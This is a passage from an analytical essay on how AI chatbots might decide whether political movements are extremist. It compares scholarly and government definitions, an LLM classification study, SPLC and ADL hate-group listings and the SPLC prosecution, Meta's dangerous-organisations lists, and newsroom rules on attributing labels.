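The accompanying guidance, which the government calls an essential part of the definition, narrows it. Intolerance has to mean active repression, not just strong dislike. Officials should look first for intention and, if that is unclear, for a pattern of behaviour, typically three or more instances within six months. The definition is not meant for parties that want to change the constitution democratically, or for protest groups that are sometimes disruptive but do not threaten rights or democracy. Wrecking equipment for a political cause can make a group terrorist under the Terrorism Act, but the 2024 definition treats the group as extremist only if its ideology is based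 on violence, hatred or intolerance.

The 2024 text contains an assurance that people with conservative views will not count as extremists, but the argument about how officials think has continued. In November 2026, news broke of an internal Home Office paper on "Christian extremism". According to Christian Today's *Leaked Home Office report links 'Christian extremism' to traditionalist beliefs*, the paper lists concerns about immigration and multiculturalism among the associated characteristics. A model trained on such documents could easily confuse characteristics that often accompany extremism with the criteria for it.

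In *Extremism* (2022), the philosopher Quassim Cassam distinguishes extremism of ideology, of methods and of mindset. An extreme ideology takes certain political ideas to their limits. Extreme methods need not be violent. An extremist mindset is a set of attitudes, such as a preoccupation with purity and a horror of compromise, that people with opposite beliefs may share. A group can be extreme in one respect and not in the others, so a model following Cassam would often have to answer "Is it extremist?" by explaining in which respect.

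### Distance from the mainstream, or hostility to rights

A *relative* definition of extremism is based on how far a group is from the mainstream of its society. A *substantive* definition is based on what the group wants or does, and usually on whether it is hostile to other people's rights or to pluralism.

Relative definitions are common and close to everyday speech. Berger quotes one by the scholars Coleman and Bartoli, which describes extremism as activities "of a character far removed from the ordinary". With them, people can revise their judgements as society changes, which some experts consider necessary. *Redefining Extremism* (2024), from the British defence think tank RUSI, supports adapting a definition when the context changes considerably. It was discussing programmes to prevent extremism, which have to keep up with current threats. That reason is weaker for a chatbot, because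 people also ask it about the past.

Berger's main objection to a relative definition is how it would have classified past movements. It would have made extremists of people who opposed slavery when slavery was normal. The Nazis were a fringe party in 1924 and the largest party in Germany by 1933, so under this definition they stopped being extremists just as they gained the power to commit their worst crimes. Scholars also have not agreed on a threshold, so a movement with 20% support could fall on either side. The result also depends on whose opinions count. Many white Americans thought slavery was normal, but Berger asks why anyone should leave Black Americans out of the calculation.

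A pollster can at least measure where the mainstream lies, but a language model's baseline for what is normal comes largely from its training text. Ceron and colleagues found far more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in the training data of several open models. A model that classified groups by their distance from that text might therefore rate right-wing movements as more marginal than they are among voters, although nobody seems to have tested this.

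Most definitions that scholars now defend are at least partly substantive. The political scientist Uwe Backes defines extremism as the opposite of democracy, and Germany's domestic intelligence service uses a similar idea. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, emphasises the belief that one identity group is superior to others. Berger's definition and the British one are also substantive. Schmid's is mixed, since he holds that extremism can only be judged against the mainstream thought of its period, but most of the traits he lists would be the same in any period.

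Substantive definitions are more stable, but whoever writes one has to choose which values to protect. If the standard is democracy, it is unclear what extremism means in an undemocratic country, and Schmid limits his list to democratic societies. Berger objects that such definitions, including Britain's 2024 definition, tend to exempt the state, but ISD welcomed the British definition for its emphasis on human rights.

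### A test on the suffragettes

In the years before the First World War, militants of the Women's Social and Political Union, which campaigned for British women's right to vote, smashed windows, burned empty buildings and planted bombs. Most supporters of votes for women did none of this. Schmid calls the suffragettes "mostly non-violent activists" whose actions were often illegal but not illegitimate, certainly by today's standards. That description fits the wider movement better than its militant wing, which is a harder case for a scholarly definition.

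| Definition | Probable result for the militants | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | Extremist in 1913, but not if they made the same demand today | Whose opinions count as the mainstream |
| Schmid | Radical | Giving more weight to the bombs than to the democratic aim |
| British government (2024) | Not extremist | Deciding that a campaign of arson makes an ideology "based on violence" |
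| Berger | Not extremist | Evidence that they would have stayed hostile after winning the vote |
| Cassam | Ideology not extreme, methods open to argument | A judgement on whether the violence was necessary and proportionate |

Under the relative definition, the result changes even though the campaigners' demand stays the same. It is also odd to call a campaign for women's right to vote far from the mainstream if women's opinions count towards the mainstream.

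Berger's definition gives a steadier answer. The militants wanted a specific reform and suspended their campaign when war broke out in 1914, so their hostility was evidently conditional. But by the same reasoning, a group that bombed buildings for years over a single achievable demand would not be extremist. Berger accepts that people could, at least in theory, use terrorist tactics for non-extremist reasons. Many users would be baffled if a chatbot said such a group was not extremist without also mentioning the bombings.

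In *Replies to Elizabeth Frazer and Daniel Gordon*, Cassam argues that nobody can identify methods extremism from the method alone, because it depends on the context, including the moral question of whether the cause is just. He says people who use "proportionate, discriminating, and necessary violence" for a just cause are not necessarily methods extremists. He also describes the hunger strike of the IRA prisoner Bobby Sands as an extreme method in one sense, because so few people could endure it. Imprisoned suffragettes also went on hunger strike.

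In current disputes, too, a definition helps to identify the relevant facts, but a model still has to establish them. Whether the AfD meets Berger's definition depends heavily on whether its politicians use "remigration" only for the lawful return of foreigners, as the party told the court in Cologne, or for something that would also affect German citizens with foreign roots. For Palestine Action, a model would have to establish whether the group attacked companies because of their actions or Jews because they were Jewish. Jewish organisations on opposite sides disputed this at the Supreme Court.

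### Whether scholars can be expected to agree

In 1956 the philosopher W.B. Gallie argued that people will never settle the proper use of certain concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, however carefully they reason. These *essentially contested concepts* express a value judgement and have several components that people can rank differently. All sides accept some of the same examples, so their disagreement is more than confusion.

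Extremism fits this description fairly well. Berger writes that almost everyone understands that Nazis and Islamic State have something in common, and scholars argue over what it is. Gallie's account fits less well in one respect, because he was thinking of achievements that rival groups want to claim for themselves. Hardly anyone wants to be called an extremist, and the dispute is mostly over whom to call one.

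Cassam describes the concept as "irreducibly normative and essentially contested", meaning that nobody can remove the value judgement from it. His fellow philosopher Rik Peels objected that social scientists would then have to decide whether an organisation's cause was just before they could classify it. Cassam replied that researchers manage to study child abuse, although harm to a child is also a matter of values. The comparison is limited, since people agree much more about what harms a child than about which political causes are just. A model is also in a worse position than a social scientist. Claude, for example, could hardly call a movement's cause just while following Anthropic's instruction to be cautious with political opinions.

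*Non-normative political extremism* (2019), an article in the journal Terrorism and Political Violence, proposes the opposite solution, a non-pejorative analytical definition that requires the analyst to argue for each classification. This could work among scholars who have read the article, but chatbot users have not read it, and most of them will take "extremist" as an insult.

Scholars have made little progress towards an agreed definition of extremism. Astrid Bötticher attempted one in 2017, in *Toward Academic Consensus Definitions of Radicalism and Extremism*, working mainly from German usage. In 2024 Dono, Alzate and Sabucedo, in *Slicing the Gordian Knot of Political Extremism*, still found that scholars used the term in several senses, confused it with radicalism and were unsure whether it had to involve violence. Because there is no single scholarly definition, a model can truthfully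 say only that a group meets a particular one, such as Berger's. If it doesn't say whose definition it is using, it is again presenting the label as its own judgment.

This would matter less if the rival definitions picked out the same groups despite their different wording.

### Three definitions and four models

Nikolaev and Mattheis provide some evidence on that point. In their August 2026 study, they had four language models read the 200,000 documents they had sampled from Dolma, the open training corpus. Each prompt gave the model a definition of extremism and told it to judge only the content, not the source or author, and to answer only "Yes" or "No". They tested Berger's, Schmid's and the British definition separately, then used a combined prompt that asked whether the document met any of the three. They used the core wording of the British definition without the guidance that narrows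 it.

| Texts judged extremist | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger | 1,356 | 373 | 367 | 301 |
| Schmid | 1,058 | 680 | 329 | 205 |
| British | 587 | 519 | 315 | 195 |
| Both Berger and Schmid | 687 | 316 | 252 | 155 |
| Both Berger and British | 525 | 309 | 258 | 153 |
| Both Schmid and British | 499 | 457 | 273 | 154 |
| Combined prompt | 1,262 | 986 | 526 | 390 |

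With Gemma 4, a Google model, 246 texts met Schmid's definition or the British one, and 154 of them (63%) met both. These were the two closest definitions, yet more than a third of the texts met only one of them. The overlap between Berger's definition and the British one was 45%.

Many of those disagreements were over doubtful cases. The researchers had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, check every flagged text against the combined definition. It confirmed 157 of the texts Gemma 4 had flagged using Schmid's definition and 150 of those it had flagged using the British one. The two confirmed sets shared 135 texts, which raises the agreement to 78%. Nikolaev and Mattheis conclude that the two definitions are almost equivalent in practice. Their conclusion seems fair for clear cases, but people tend to argue about the unclear ones.

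The choice of model made more difference than the choice of definition. With the British definition, Llama flagged three times as many texts as Gemma 4. Gemma 4 flagged only about one and a half times as many texts with the broadest definition as with the narrowest. Which definition was broadest also varied by model. Three models flagged the most texts with Berger's definition, while Qwen 2.5 flagged the fewest with it. The second check narrowed these gaps but did not close them, leaving 225 of Llama's texts and 150 of Gemma 4's under the British definition.

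The combined prompt tested consistency, since a text that meets one definition must also meet "any of" three. Llama failed the test, flagging fewer texts with the combined prompt than with Berger's definition alone, and the researchers judged it unreliable. Gemma 4 flagged 301 texts under Berger's definition alone but rejected 69 of them when the prompt also included the other two definitions.

Qwen 2.5 was much more consistent and rejected only 14 of 373, but GPT-4o mini disagreed with more than half of Qwen's choices. Nikolaev and Mattheis infer that Qwen 2.5 has stable criteria of its own, which do not quite match the definitions in the prompt. If so, this weakens the argument that users can check a model's answer. They can compare the answer with the definition the model quotes, but the model may have used some other criterion to reach it.

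Mattheis herself read 30 texts that both Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini had accepted, ten for each definition. She found extremist narratives in ten of them, five from the British definition's batch, three from Schmid's and two from Berger's. Batches of ten are too small to rank the definitions, because differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

The other 20 were not all mistakes, because Mattheis looked for known extremist narratives, promotion of extremist figures and extremist conspiracy theories, a test that none of the three definitions uses. For example, four of the texts in Berger's batch were hate speech, and some may well have met Berger's definition, which counts verbal attacks as hostile action. Other texts were clearly misclassified, including four news reports on extremism or terrorism. A model that mistakes a report about extremists for extremist speech could also wrongly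 label a group extremist because it appears mostly in such reports.

### From texts to movements

The study classified texts, which is easier than classifying a movement. Its prompts told the models to ignore the author, so the models never had to decide whether a statement represented a whole group or only one member, a question that was central to the AfD's case in Cologne. Movements also act, split and change their programmes. Berger applies his definition mainly to ideological texts, which he reads closely and in their historical context. A chatbot with a few search results has much less material to judge from.

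Local knowledge also matters. Four of the 30 texts came from political discussions outside Europe and North America, and Mattheis could not classify them without more context. A model will probably have similar trouble classifying a small movement in a country that its training text barely covers.

Governments may also influence the evidence. None of the 30 texts contained jihadist narratives. Nikolaev and Mattheis suggest this may be because platforms remove material from officially banned terrorist organisations, most of which are jihadist. If they are right, a model that applies a scholar's definition to online material will have less evidence about groups that governments have banned than about groups they haven't.

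To apply a definition fairly, a developer would need a record of what each movement has said and done, a way to tell official positions from stray remarks, and a rule for how much evidence is enough. Compiling such records for hundreds of groups is slow and expensive. Monitoring organisations already do this work, but they use their own definitions of a hate group.

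## The view that models should rely on monitoring organisations and platform lists

On this view, a model asked about a political movement should rely on the findings of organisations that monitor extremism. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights organisation, has published a count of American hate groups every year since 1990. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish organisation founded to fight antisemitism, also tracks American extremists. The model could also consult platforms' lists of groups whose supporters they remove.

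### What specialists can offer

The case for relying on monitoring organisations is strongest in the United States, which has no official list of domestic terrorist groups. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) documented 1,263 hate and antigovernment groups in 2025 (*Join the Movement Against Hate and Extremism*). A user who asks about a small militia or a racist church will find no court ruling on it and perhaps only a few local news stories, but the SPLC may have followed it for a decade.

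Long experience helps specialists with tasks that are difficult for models, such as recognising a slogan borrowed from an older movement or a group that has changed its name. Specialists can also get information that isn't on the web. For decades the SPLC paid informants inside racist organisations. Walter Olson of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls that programme "very successful" at recruiting. In *Judge Denies Motion to Toss SPLC Indictment*, Olson (2026) writes that the SPLC has pointed to at least a dozen cases in which the FBI got help from its informants or acted on its information.

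Monitoring organisations also publish more of their evidence than governments do, which often keep part of theirs secret. An SPLC profile typically includes quotations, dates and a history of the group, so a reader who doubts the label can look at the evidence for it.

### How the SPLC and the ADL define a hate group

The SPLC calls an organisation a hate group if its beliefs or practices attack or malign an entire class of people, typically for characteristics they cannot change. The full wording, reproduced in a reference work published by ABC-CLIO, allows evidence from the group's official statements or principles, its leaders' statements, and its activities. A group can meet the definition without committing violence or any other crime. The definition is substantive, like J.M. Berger's, but easier to meet, because a group need only malign people and does not have to regard hostility to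 them as essential. The word "typically" leaves room for classes that people can leave, such as immigrants without legal status.

SPLC researchers collect tips and read websites, message boards and news reports. The SPLC's *Frequently asked questions about hate and antigovernment groups* (2017) concedes that this work is extremely difficult because some groups hide their activities and others greatly exaggerate them. The SPLC puts antigovernment groups, such as militias, in a separate category from hate groups. It also publishes profiles of individuals but does not list them as hate groups.

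Berger has criticised this method. In comments that ABC-CLIO also reprints, he said that hate groups and extremist groups are hard to define even with extensive technical criteria, and harder in the SPLC's case because it keeps discretion over how and when it applies its labels. The definition describes what kind of thing counts as hate, but not how many hostile statements are enough or how recent they have to be.

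The ADL defines a hate group as an organisation whose goals and activities are based primarily or substantially on antipathy towards people of another race, religion, nationality, gender or sexual identity. It adds that having bigoted members is not usually enough, because the group itself must have a hateful purpose. This is similar to the German rule that extremist aims must shape a party's overall character. But the ADL has used a relative definition of "extremism", which it says covers the movement to abolish slavery. A model that used the ADL's labels would have to distinguish between the two definitions.

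The ADL has no annual list like the SPLC's. Its nearest equivalent was an online Glossary of Extremism with more than 1,000 entries, including one on Turning Point USA, the conservative youth organisation that Charlie Kirk founded. After Kirk's murder in September 2025, conservatives criticised that entry, and at the end of the month the ADL withdrew the whole glossary. It said many entries were out of date and people had deliberately misrepresented other entries. It kept its database of hate symbols. Copies of the old entries probably remain in the training text of many models, which could keep citing the ADL for descriptions it no longer publishes.

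### How the Dustin Inman Society became a hate group

Court records from a libel case show in unusual detail how the SPLC classified one group. D.A. King began campaigning against illegal immigration in 2003. He named his organisation, the Dustin Inman Society, after a young man from the Atlanta area who died in a car accident involving an immigrant in the country illegally. For years the SPLC listed the society as "nativist extremist", a lesser category for groups that target individual immigrants rather than immigration policies.

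In 2011 Heidi Beirich, who ran the SPLC's research arm, the Intelligence Project, told a reporter why the society was not on the list of hate groups. She said King was "working on his legislation through the political process" and was not out to confront and threaten immigrants. Her description does not fit the lesser category very well either, since working on legislation is the opposite of targeting individuals.

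According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), the SPLC looked again because a reporter from the Atlanta Journal-Constitution called on 18 October 2017 for a comment on King. In an email, the reporter mentioned that the society was soliciting donations through U.S. Inc., which Beirich had not known. She had written extensively about the founder of U.S. Inc., John Tanton, whom the SPLC describes as a white nationalist and the chief architect of the anti-immigrant movement. She concluded that if the society raised money through a Tanton group, it "was working very closely with white supremacists". She told her staff to look into it but not to expect a decision for a while.

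Within two months, a research analyst, Swathi Shanmugasundaram, wrote a report that drew on several kinds of evidence and proposed listing the society as an "anti-immigrant hate group". Beirich reviewed the report and approved the change in December 2017.

| Evidence in the analyst's report | What it shows directly | What a reader still has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| The society took donations through U.S. Inc. | A financial tie to Tanton's network | That the society shared the network's views |
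| King wrote four articles for Tanton's publishing house and spoke at an event supporting it | He worked with the network | That what he wrote or said maligned immigrants |
| King filed 18 of 19 complaints to Georgia's immigration enforcement board | He wanted the state to enforce its immigration laws | That his motive was hostility to immigrants |
| King often commented on immigration online and shared posts from accounts such as Voice of Europe | What he chose to say and pass on | That the posts attack a whole class of people |
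| The society campaigned "against immigrants in Georgia" | Nothing, because this is the conclusion | Everything |

When lawyers later asked Beirich to justify the decision, she called it "a totality-of-evidence situation", meaning that no single item decided the matter. She cited the society's links with several organisations whose leaders, she said, had made blatantly racist or white supremacist statements, and added that King's own statements "obviously vilify all immigrants". The SPLC considered the links, statements and activities together and judged that they met the definition. It used no points system or minimum, so a second analyst with the same file could reasonably have reached a different conclusion.

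The SPLC's definition does not mention links to other groups, yet a link prompted the review and took up most of Beirich's explanation. Such links can still be good evidence. King said he was very proud to call Tanton a friend and a "personal hero", which suggests the relationship was more than a convenient way to collect donations. But a model that relied on the listing would be relying on an inference from King's associations as well as on his own words.

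Much of the evidence was also old. The SPLC announced the listing without explanation on 10 February 2018 and published its profile of the society about 11 months later, after several analysts and editors had checked it. One of the profile's harshest quotations comes from a 2006 article in which King described an almost uncontrollable impulse to "personally deport these Third World invaders". U.S. Inc. gave the society $5,000 in 2007. King helped write a strict state immigration law in 2011, the same year Beirich cited his legislative work as a reason for the milder label. Some of the evidence was more recent, including social media posts and a 2017 law. On the whole, though, the SPLC seems to have changed its mind mainly because it learned more about the society, rather than because the society had changed.

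King maintained that he opposed only illegal immigration. Several members of the society's advisory board, and his own sister, had immigrated legally. He agreed that groups like his could be called anti-immigrant if "immigrant" includes people who cross the border illegally, as it does in the SPLC's usage. The dispute was therefore partly about the meaning of "immigrant", and a chatbot that repeats "anti-immigrant hate group" without explaining the SPLC's usage will mislead some readers about what the society opposed.

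The society also alleged that the SPLC had listed it to gain an advantage in the Georgia legislature, where SPLC lobbyists were fighting a bill it supported. It dropped this theory after the two sides exchanged evidence, and accepted that the SPLC had carried out a real investigation. The SPLC reviews its listings each year. In 2020 and 2021 a different official renewed the society's listing based on updated reports, but the profile stayed the same apart from some links and one redacted slur, so readers could not see what the new reviews had found. The society asked the SPLC to remove the listing and sued for defamation when it refused. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for the SPLC without deciding whether the label was correct.

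### The critics and the SPLC's replies

Conservatives have complained for years that the SPLC puts ordinary political opponents on the same map as the Ku Klux Klan. Tyler O'Neil, a reporter for the conservative Daily Signal who has written a book against the organisation, is one of the most persistent critics. In *Just How Deceptive Is the SPLC's 'Hate Map'?* (2023), he argues that the map targets mainstream conservative and Christian groups and includes organisations that barely exist.

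The first complaint is about the criterion for listing. The SPLC lists Coral Ridge Ministries, a Christian media company that opposes homosexual conduct on religious grounds, as an "anti-LGBTQ hate group". When it expanded this category in 2010, the SPLC said that regarding homosexuality as unbiblical does not qualify a group for listing. It said it lists groups that spread discredited claims about gay people and engage in repeated, groundless name-calling. This distinction is reasonable in principle, but applying it depends on which claims are false and how often a group repeats them, and users can't learn either from the label alone.

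The second complaint is about how the SPLC counts groups. The SPLC replies that it repeats the process each year and reconsiders groups that are no longer active. Even so, a dot on its map can stand for a large organisation or for a few people with a website. Totals from different years are also hard to compare. An older SPLC directory listed 917 hate groups, but the 1,263 for 2025 include antigovernment groups, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how much hate has grown.

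O'Neil also accuses the SPLC of having a financial motive. Testifying to a House of Representatives committee in May 2026, O'Neil quoted Bob Moser, a former SPLC employee, who recalled that every annual report showed hate rising and that staff joked about "making hate pay". The organisation's net assets grew from $238 million in 2010 to $787 million in 2023. A body that raises money by warning about hate groups has some incentive to find more of them, just as a security service has an incentive to find threats. That is a reason to check the SPLC's evidence, but it does not show that any particular listing is wrong.

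The SPLC has admitted at least one serious mistake. In 2018 it apologised to Maajid Nawaz, a British campaigner against Islamist extremism, for including him in a guide to anti-Muslim extremists, and paid him and his organisation $3.375 million. Such mistakes matter because a listing can harm those labelled. Coral Ridge could not receive donations through Amazon's charity scheme because of its listing. In 2012 a man who shot a security guard at the Family Research Council, a Christian lobbying group, told the FBI that he had found his target on the SPLC's website.

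These disputes are mostly about groups that campaign on immigration, religion or sexuality and work through elections and legislatures. Few concern the Klan or openly neo-Nazi organisations. Users are most likely to need help with the groups that campaign on these issues, so the SPLC's judgement is least widely accepted in the cases where it would be most useful to a model.

### The federal prosecution of the SPLC

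The FBI used to treat both organisations as partners. In early October 2025 its director, Kash Patel, ended its relationship with the ADL and then with the SPLC, which he called "a partisan smear machine". The SPLC had already angered many conservatives by including Turning Point USA in a report on hate and extremism.

On 21 April 2026 a federal grand jury in Alabama indicted the SPLC on 11 counts. *Southern Poverty Law Center Indicted on Federal Fraud Charges* (Wang, 2026) lists six counts of wire fraud, four of false statements to a federally insured bank and one of conspiracy to conceal the source of money. Prosecutors say that the SPLC told donors it would "dismantle" violent extremist groups while secretly paying their leaders and members, and that it hid the payments behind fictitious businesses such as Rare Books Warehouse. They put the payments at more than $3 million between 2014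 and 2023. A revised indictment in June raised the alleged total to about $4.1 million since 2010 without adding charges.

The SPLC pleaded not guilty on 7 May. It says that the people it paid were informants, that the false business names protected them, and that the programme saved lives. It also accuses the Trump administration of prosecuting it for political reasons. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, had said on television that the Justice Department had no information suggesting that the SPLC shared what it learned with the police. Prosecutors withdrew that claim in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Clarifies Remarks on Southern Poverty Law Center Charges* (2026).

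On 7 August, Judge Emily Marks refused to dismiss the case as vindictive. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Southern Poverty Law Center*, she held that the SPLC had not met the high burden of proof for that claim. Her ruling does not mean that the charges are sound. Olson considers the bank charges much stronger than the donor fraud charges, because almost any false statement made to influence a bank is a crime, while most donors would probably have applauded the use of informants.

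In August prosecutors also charged Beirich, who had approved the listing of the Dustin Inman Society, with three counts of conspiracy, bringing the total to 14. News From The States' *Former SPLC executive pleads not guilty in DOJ prosecution of nonprofit* (2026) reports that she and the SPLC denied all the charges against them. Marks has moved the trial from 5 October to 1 February 2027 to give Beirich's lawyers time to prepare, according to O'Neil (2026), in *Judge Rejects Leftist Group's Motion to Sever Its Case From Former CFO*.

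None of the charges against the SPLC concerns the accuracy of its listings. The groups in the indictment include the Klan, the Aryan Nations and the neo-Nazi National Alliance, and prosecutors agree with the SPLC's label for them, calling them racist and violent extremist groups. A guilty verdict would show that the SPLC deceived donors or banks, but neither verdict would show whether Coral Ridge or the Dustin Inman Society is listed correctly.

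Two of the allegations do bear on how far a model should trust the SPLC's research. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) alleges that a paid informant who led a faction of the Aryan Nations asked the SPLC to soften its online profile of him so that it would not put off new recruits, and that an employee did so. If this is true, the wording of at least one profile depended on something other than the evidence, and readers would want to know how many others did. The softened profile would have made an extremist look milder than he was.

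Prosecutors also allege that informants used the SPLC's money to recruit members, hold rallies and start new chapters. Blanche has gone further and accused the SPLC of "manufacturing racism to justify its existence". Proving the narrower allegation would cast doubt on the annual count as a measure of extremist activity, because some of that activity might not have happened without the payments. It would hardly change how the groups are classified, because a Klan chapter is still part of the Klan even if an informant helped it grow.

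The prosecution could also affect the lists by reducing the SPLC's funding. Since the indictment, three large charities that manage donations for wealthy givers have stopped passing money to it. If the SPLC has to cut its research, its listings will become outdated, and models will keep repeating them.

### What platform lists are for

Platforms face a narrower problem than a chatbot does. They have to decide, millions of times a day, whether to leave a post up. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does this partly through its policy on Dangerous Organizations and Individuals. The version in force in 2025 sorts groups into two tiers:

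- Tier 1 covers terrorist organisations, hate organisations and criminal organisations such as drug cartels. Meta removes posts that glorify, support or represent them, as well as references whose intent is unclear.
- Tier 2 covers armed groups that fight soldiers rather than deliberately targeting civilians, and groups that prepare for or advocate violence but have not necessarily committed any. The restrictions on what users may post about them are lighter.

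Meta makes some of these decisions itself. It defines a hate organisation by behaviour such as threats, harassment and repeated hate speech against people with a protected characteristic. Facebook banned the Proud Boys, an American far-right group, in 2018, more than two years before Canada became the first country to list them as terrorists. Platforms, like monitoring organisations, can therefore cover groups that no state has designated.

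For terrorism, however, Meta relies heavily on the American government. Tier 1 includes every group on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organisations and everyone on the American list of "specially designated global terrorists". The four European groups that the State Department listed as antifa in November 2025 therefore belong in Tier 1 under the policy's wording, whatever Meta's staff think of them. Meta's definition of terrorism also covers only non-state actors, so a government that terrorises civilians cannot meet it.

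The company does not publish the full list. In October 2021, when the policy still had three tiers, the news site The Intercept obtained and published a version with more than 4,000 people and groups. Nearly 1,000 of the terrorism entries were marked as coming from the American list of global terrorists. Most names in the terrorism category were Muslim, Middle Eastern or South Asian, while American militias, whose members are mostly white, were largely in the tier with the lightest restrictions. Facebook replied that the list changed constantly, and that it kept the list secret to limit legal risk, protect its staff and stop banned groups from evading the rules.

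A shared database has spread the same tendency across the industry. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Members add *hashes*, digital fingerprints of terrorist images, videos and documents, to the database so that other companies can recognise the same files when someone uploads them. Each member decides what to do about a match. At first the database covered only groups on the United Nations sanctions list, whose terrorist entries are nearly all connected with al-Qaeda, Islamic State or the Taliban. After a white supremacist livestreamed his murder of Muslims in Christchurch in 2019, members added footage of attacks, and they later added attackers' manifestos. GIFCT acknowledged in 2021 that relying on government lists had tilted the database towards Islamist terrorism.

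A model that cited Meta's list as independent support for an American designation would often count the same decision twice. If platform removals explain why Mattheis found no jihadist narratives in the texts she read, the tilt can also reach a model through its training text.

### Why a rule for removing posts describes groups badly

A platform may accept many wrong removals to avoid spreading one recruitment video, and a user who loses a harmless post can appeal. A wrong description in a chatbot's answer affects the reputation of the group, which usually doesn't learn of it. Because the two tasks call for different levels of caution, a list that suits content moderation can be unsuitable for describing groups, even when it is accurate by its own standards.

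The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta set up to review its decisions, has repeatedly found the rules too blunt even for their original purpose. In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in India posted on Facebook that the Taliban had promised to reopen schools for women and girls. Meta removed the post as praise for a terrorist organisation. The Board overturned the decision that September because the policy allowed news reporting. In an earlier case, Facebook had removed a user's post about the prison conditions of Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of the Kurdish militant group PKK. Facebook had internal guidance that permitted such posts but had mislaid it for three years. Around the end of 2023, Meta replaced the ban on "praise" with a narrower one on "glorification".

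In March 2024 the Board issued an opinion on the Arabic word *shaheed*, often translated as "martyr". Meta had been removing any post that applied the word to someone on its list, and the Board noted that this probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. But people also use *shaheed* for someone who has died in an accident or a terrorist attack, and it is a common name. The Board called the ban disproportionate and recommended removing such posts only if they broke another rule or contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Meta agreed to do this in July.

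A chatbot trained to avoid whatever a platform would remove could easily repeat these mistakes. It might refuse to say that the Taliban had promised to open schools, or treat a question about a prisoner's conditions as support for his cause. Platform rules limit what users may say in favour of a group, and asking whether the group is extremist is not speaking in its favour.

Platform lists are also hard to cite. A model can cite the SPLC's listing of a organisation as a hate group and link to a profile with quotations. It usually cannot truthfully cite a listing by Meta, because Meta's list is secret, and even a leaked entry includes little of the reasoning. Meta's term "dangerous" also covers both drug cartels and neo-Nazi clubs, so a group's presence on the list does not show which label applies to it.

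### How Wikipedia rates the monitoring organisations

Much of what models have learned about the SPLC's and the ADL's labels probably came through Wikipedia, which developers commonly include in training text and search tools often retrieve. Its volunteer editors keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated, with a summary of what they agreed about each one.

In the 2025 version of that list, editors considered the SPLC generally reliable on hate groups and extremism in the United States. They also described it as a biased and opinionated advocacy group, and advised writers to attribute its views, especially when it calls an organisation a hate group. Even with attribution, they advised including the label only if it is important enough to the article's subject. Some editors doubted the SPLC's reliability on other countries.

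After a long debate in 2024, editors rated the ADL differently by subject. They judged it generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and on antisemitism where it overlaps with Israel or Zionism, partly because they thought the ADL treated criticism of Israel as antisemitic. The ADL and many other Jewish organisations protested. Editors still considered it generally reliable on American extremism unconnected with Israel, but wanted writers to attribute its labels for people and organisations. They trusted its hate symbol database for basic facts about a symbol but not for the symbol's history.

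These ratings separate the facts a monitoring organisation has collected from the label it bases on them. An editor may use the SPLC as a source for what King wrote in 2006, but should present "hate group" as the SPLC's opinion. Wikipedia's style guide has a similar rule for other contentious labels. The resulting articles may repeat "which the SPLC lists as a hate group" many times, and a model trained on them may call the group a hate group without attributing the label to the SPLC.

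## The view that models should report conduct and attribute every label

Wikipedia's editors use the SPLC's facts but attribute its label, and a chatbot could do the same with every other source that judges a movement. It would describe specifically what the movement has done, then state who calls it extremist or terrorist, since when and by what criterion. Asked about Palestine Action, it might answer: "Its activists have damaged arms factories and military aircraft. Britain banned it as a terrorist organisation in July 2025, under a law that can treat serious damage to property as terrorism. Its co-founder is challenging the ban in the Supreme Court."

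### What attribution offers readers

People who disagree about a label can still agree about what happened. A supporter and an opponent of Palestine Action can both accept that activists sprayed paint into aircraft engines at Brize Norton, even if only one of them would call it terrorism. An answer that first describes what the activists did is useful to both, but one of them will probably stop trusting an answer that starts by calling the activists terrorists.

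Attribution also lets readers assess whoever applied the label. If a model writes that "Russia's Supreme Court declared the movement extremist after a closed hearing," readers have grounds for doubt that they wouldn't get from "the movement is extremist." The developer also doesn't have to choose between official designations, scholars' definitions and watchdogs' lists, because an answer can include any of them and name the source.

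News agencies faced this problem long before chatbots did, because they sell the same report to clients in countries that disagree. In the Ynetnews opinion piece *Who is a terrorist in AP's eyes?*, a former Associated Press (AP) editor explains that the agency avoids appearing to take sides because its business depends on being widely useful. A developer with users worldwide has the same commercial reason to attribute labels. This motive could lead a developer to settle for answers that merely avoid complaints, though it does not make the practice wrong.

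### Newsroom and encyclopedia rules

The BBC has long told its journalists not to call anyone a terrorist in its own voice. Its complaints unit cited guidance in 2025 that the term "should only be used with attribution". In guidelines the unit quoted in 2023, the BBC also warned that the word can be "a barrier rather than an aid to understanding" and recommended more specific words such as "bomber", "gunman" and "kidnapper".

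Reuters has a similar tradition. The general principle in its *Standards & Values* is "Take no side, tell all sides". In a 2001 statement reproduced by Snopes, the agency said it reported people's "actions, identity or background" so that others could decide for themselves. The handbook it later put online barred journalists from applying "terrorist" to specific people, groups or events without attribution, according to The Baron's *Reuters complete handbook of journalism goes online* (2009).

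AP explains this view most fully in its guidance from late 2023, as quoted by The Jewish Press (2023). It considers the words "terrorism" and "terrorist" politicised and inconsistently applied, and believes that "detailing what happened is more precise and better serves audiences". Its journalists therefore use these words for specific acts or groups only in quotations or with attribution. They may still refer to massacres and atrocities.

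Wikipedia's style guide advises editors to avoid value-laden labels such as "terrorist", "cult" or "freedom fighter" unless reliable sources widely use them for the subject. Even then, the article should name who uses the label. A separate neutrality policy warns against the opposite mistake of presenting an undisputed fact as an opinion. Editors therefore have to decide whether a dispute exists before they attribute anything. The newsroom rules on "terrorist" treat every group alike, so journalists don't have to make that decision.

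### The BBC's wording on Hamas

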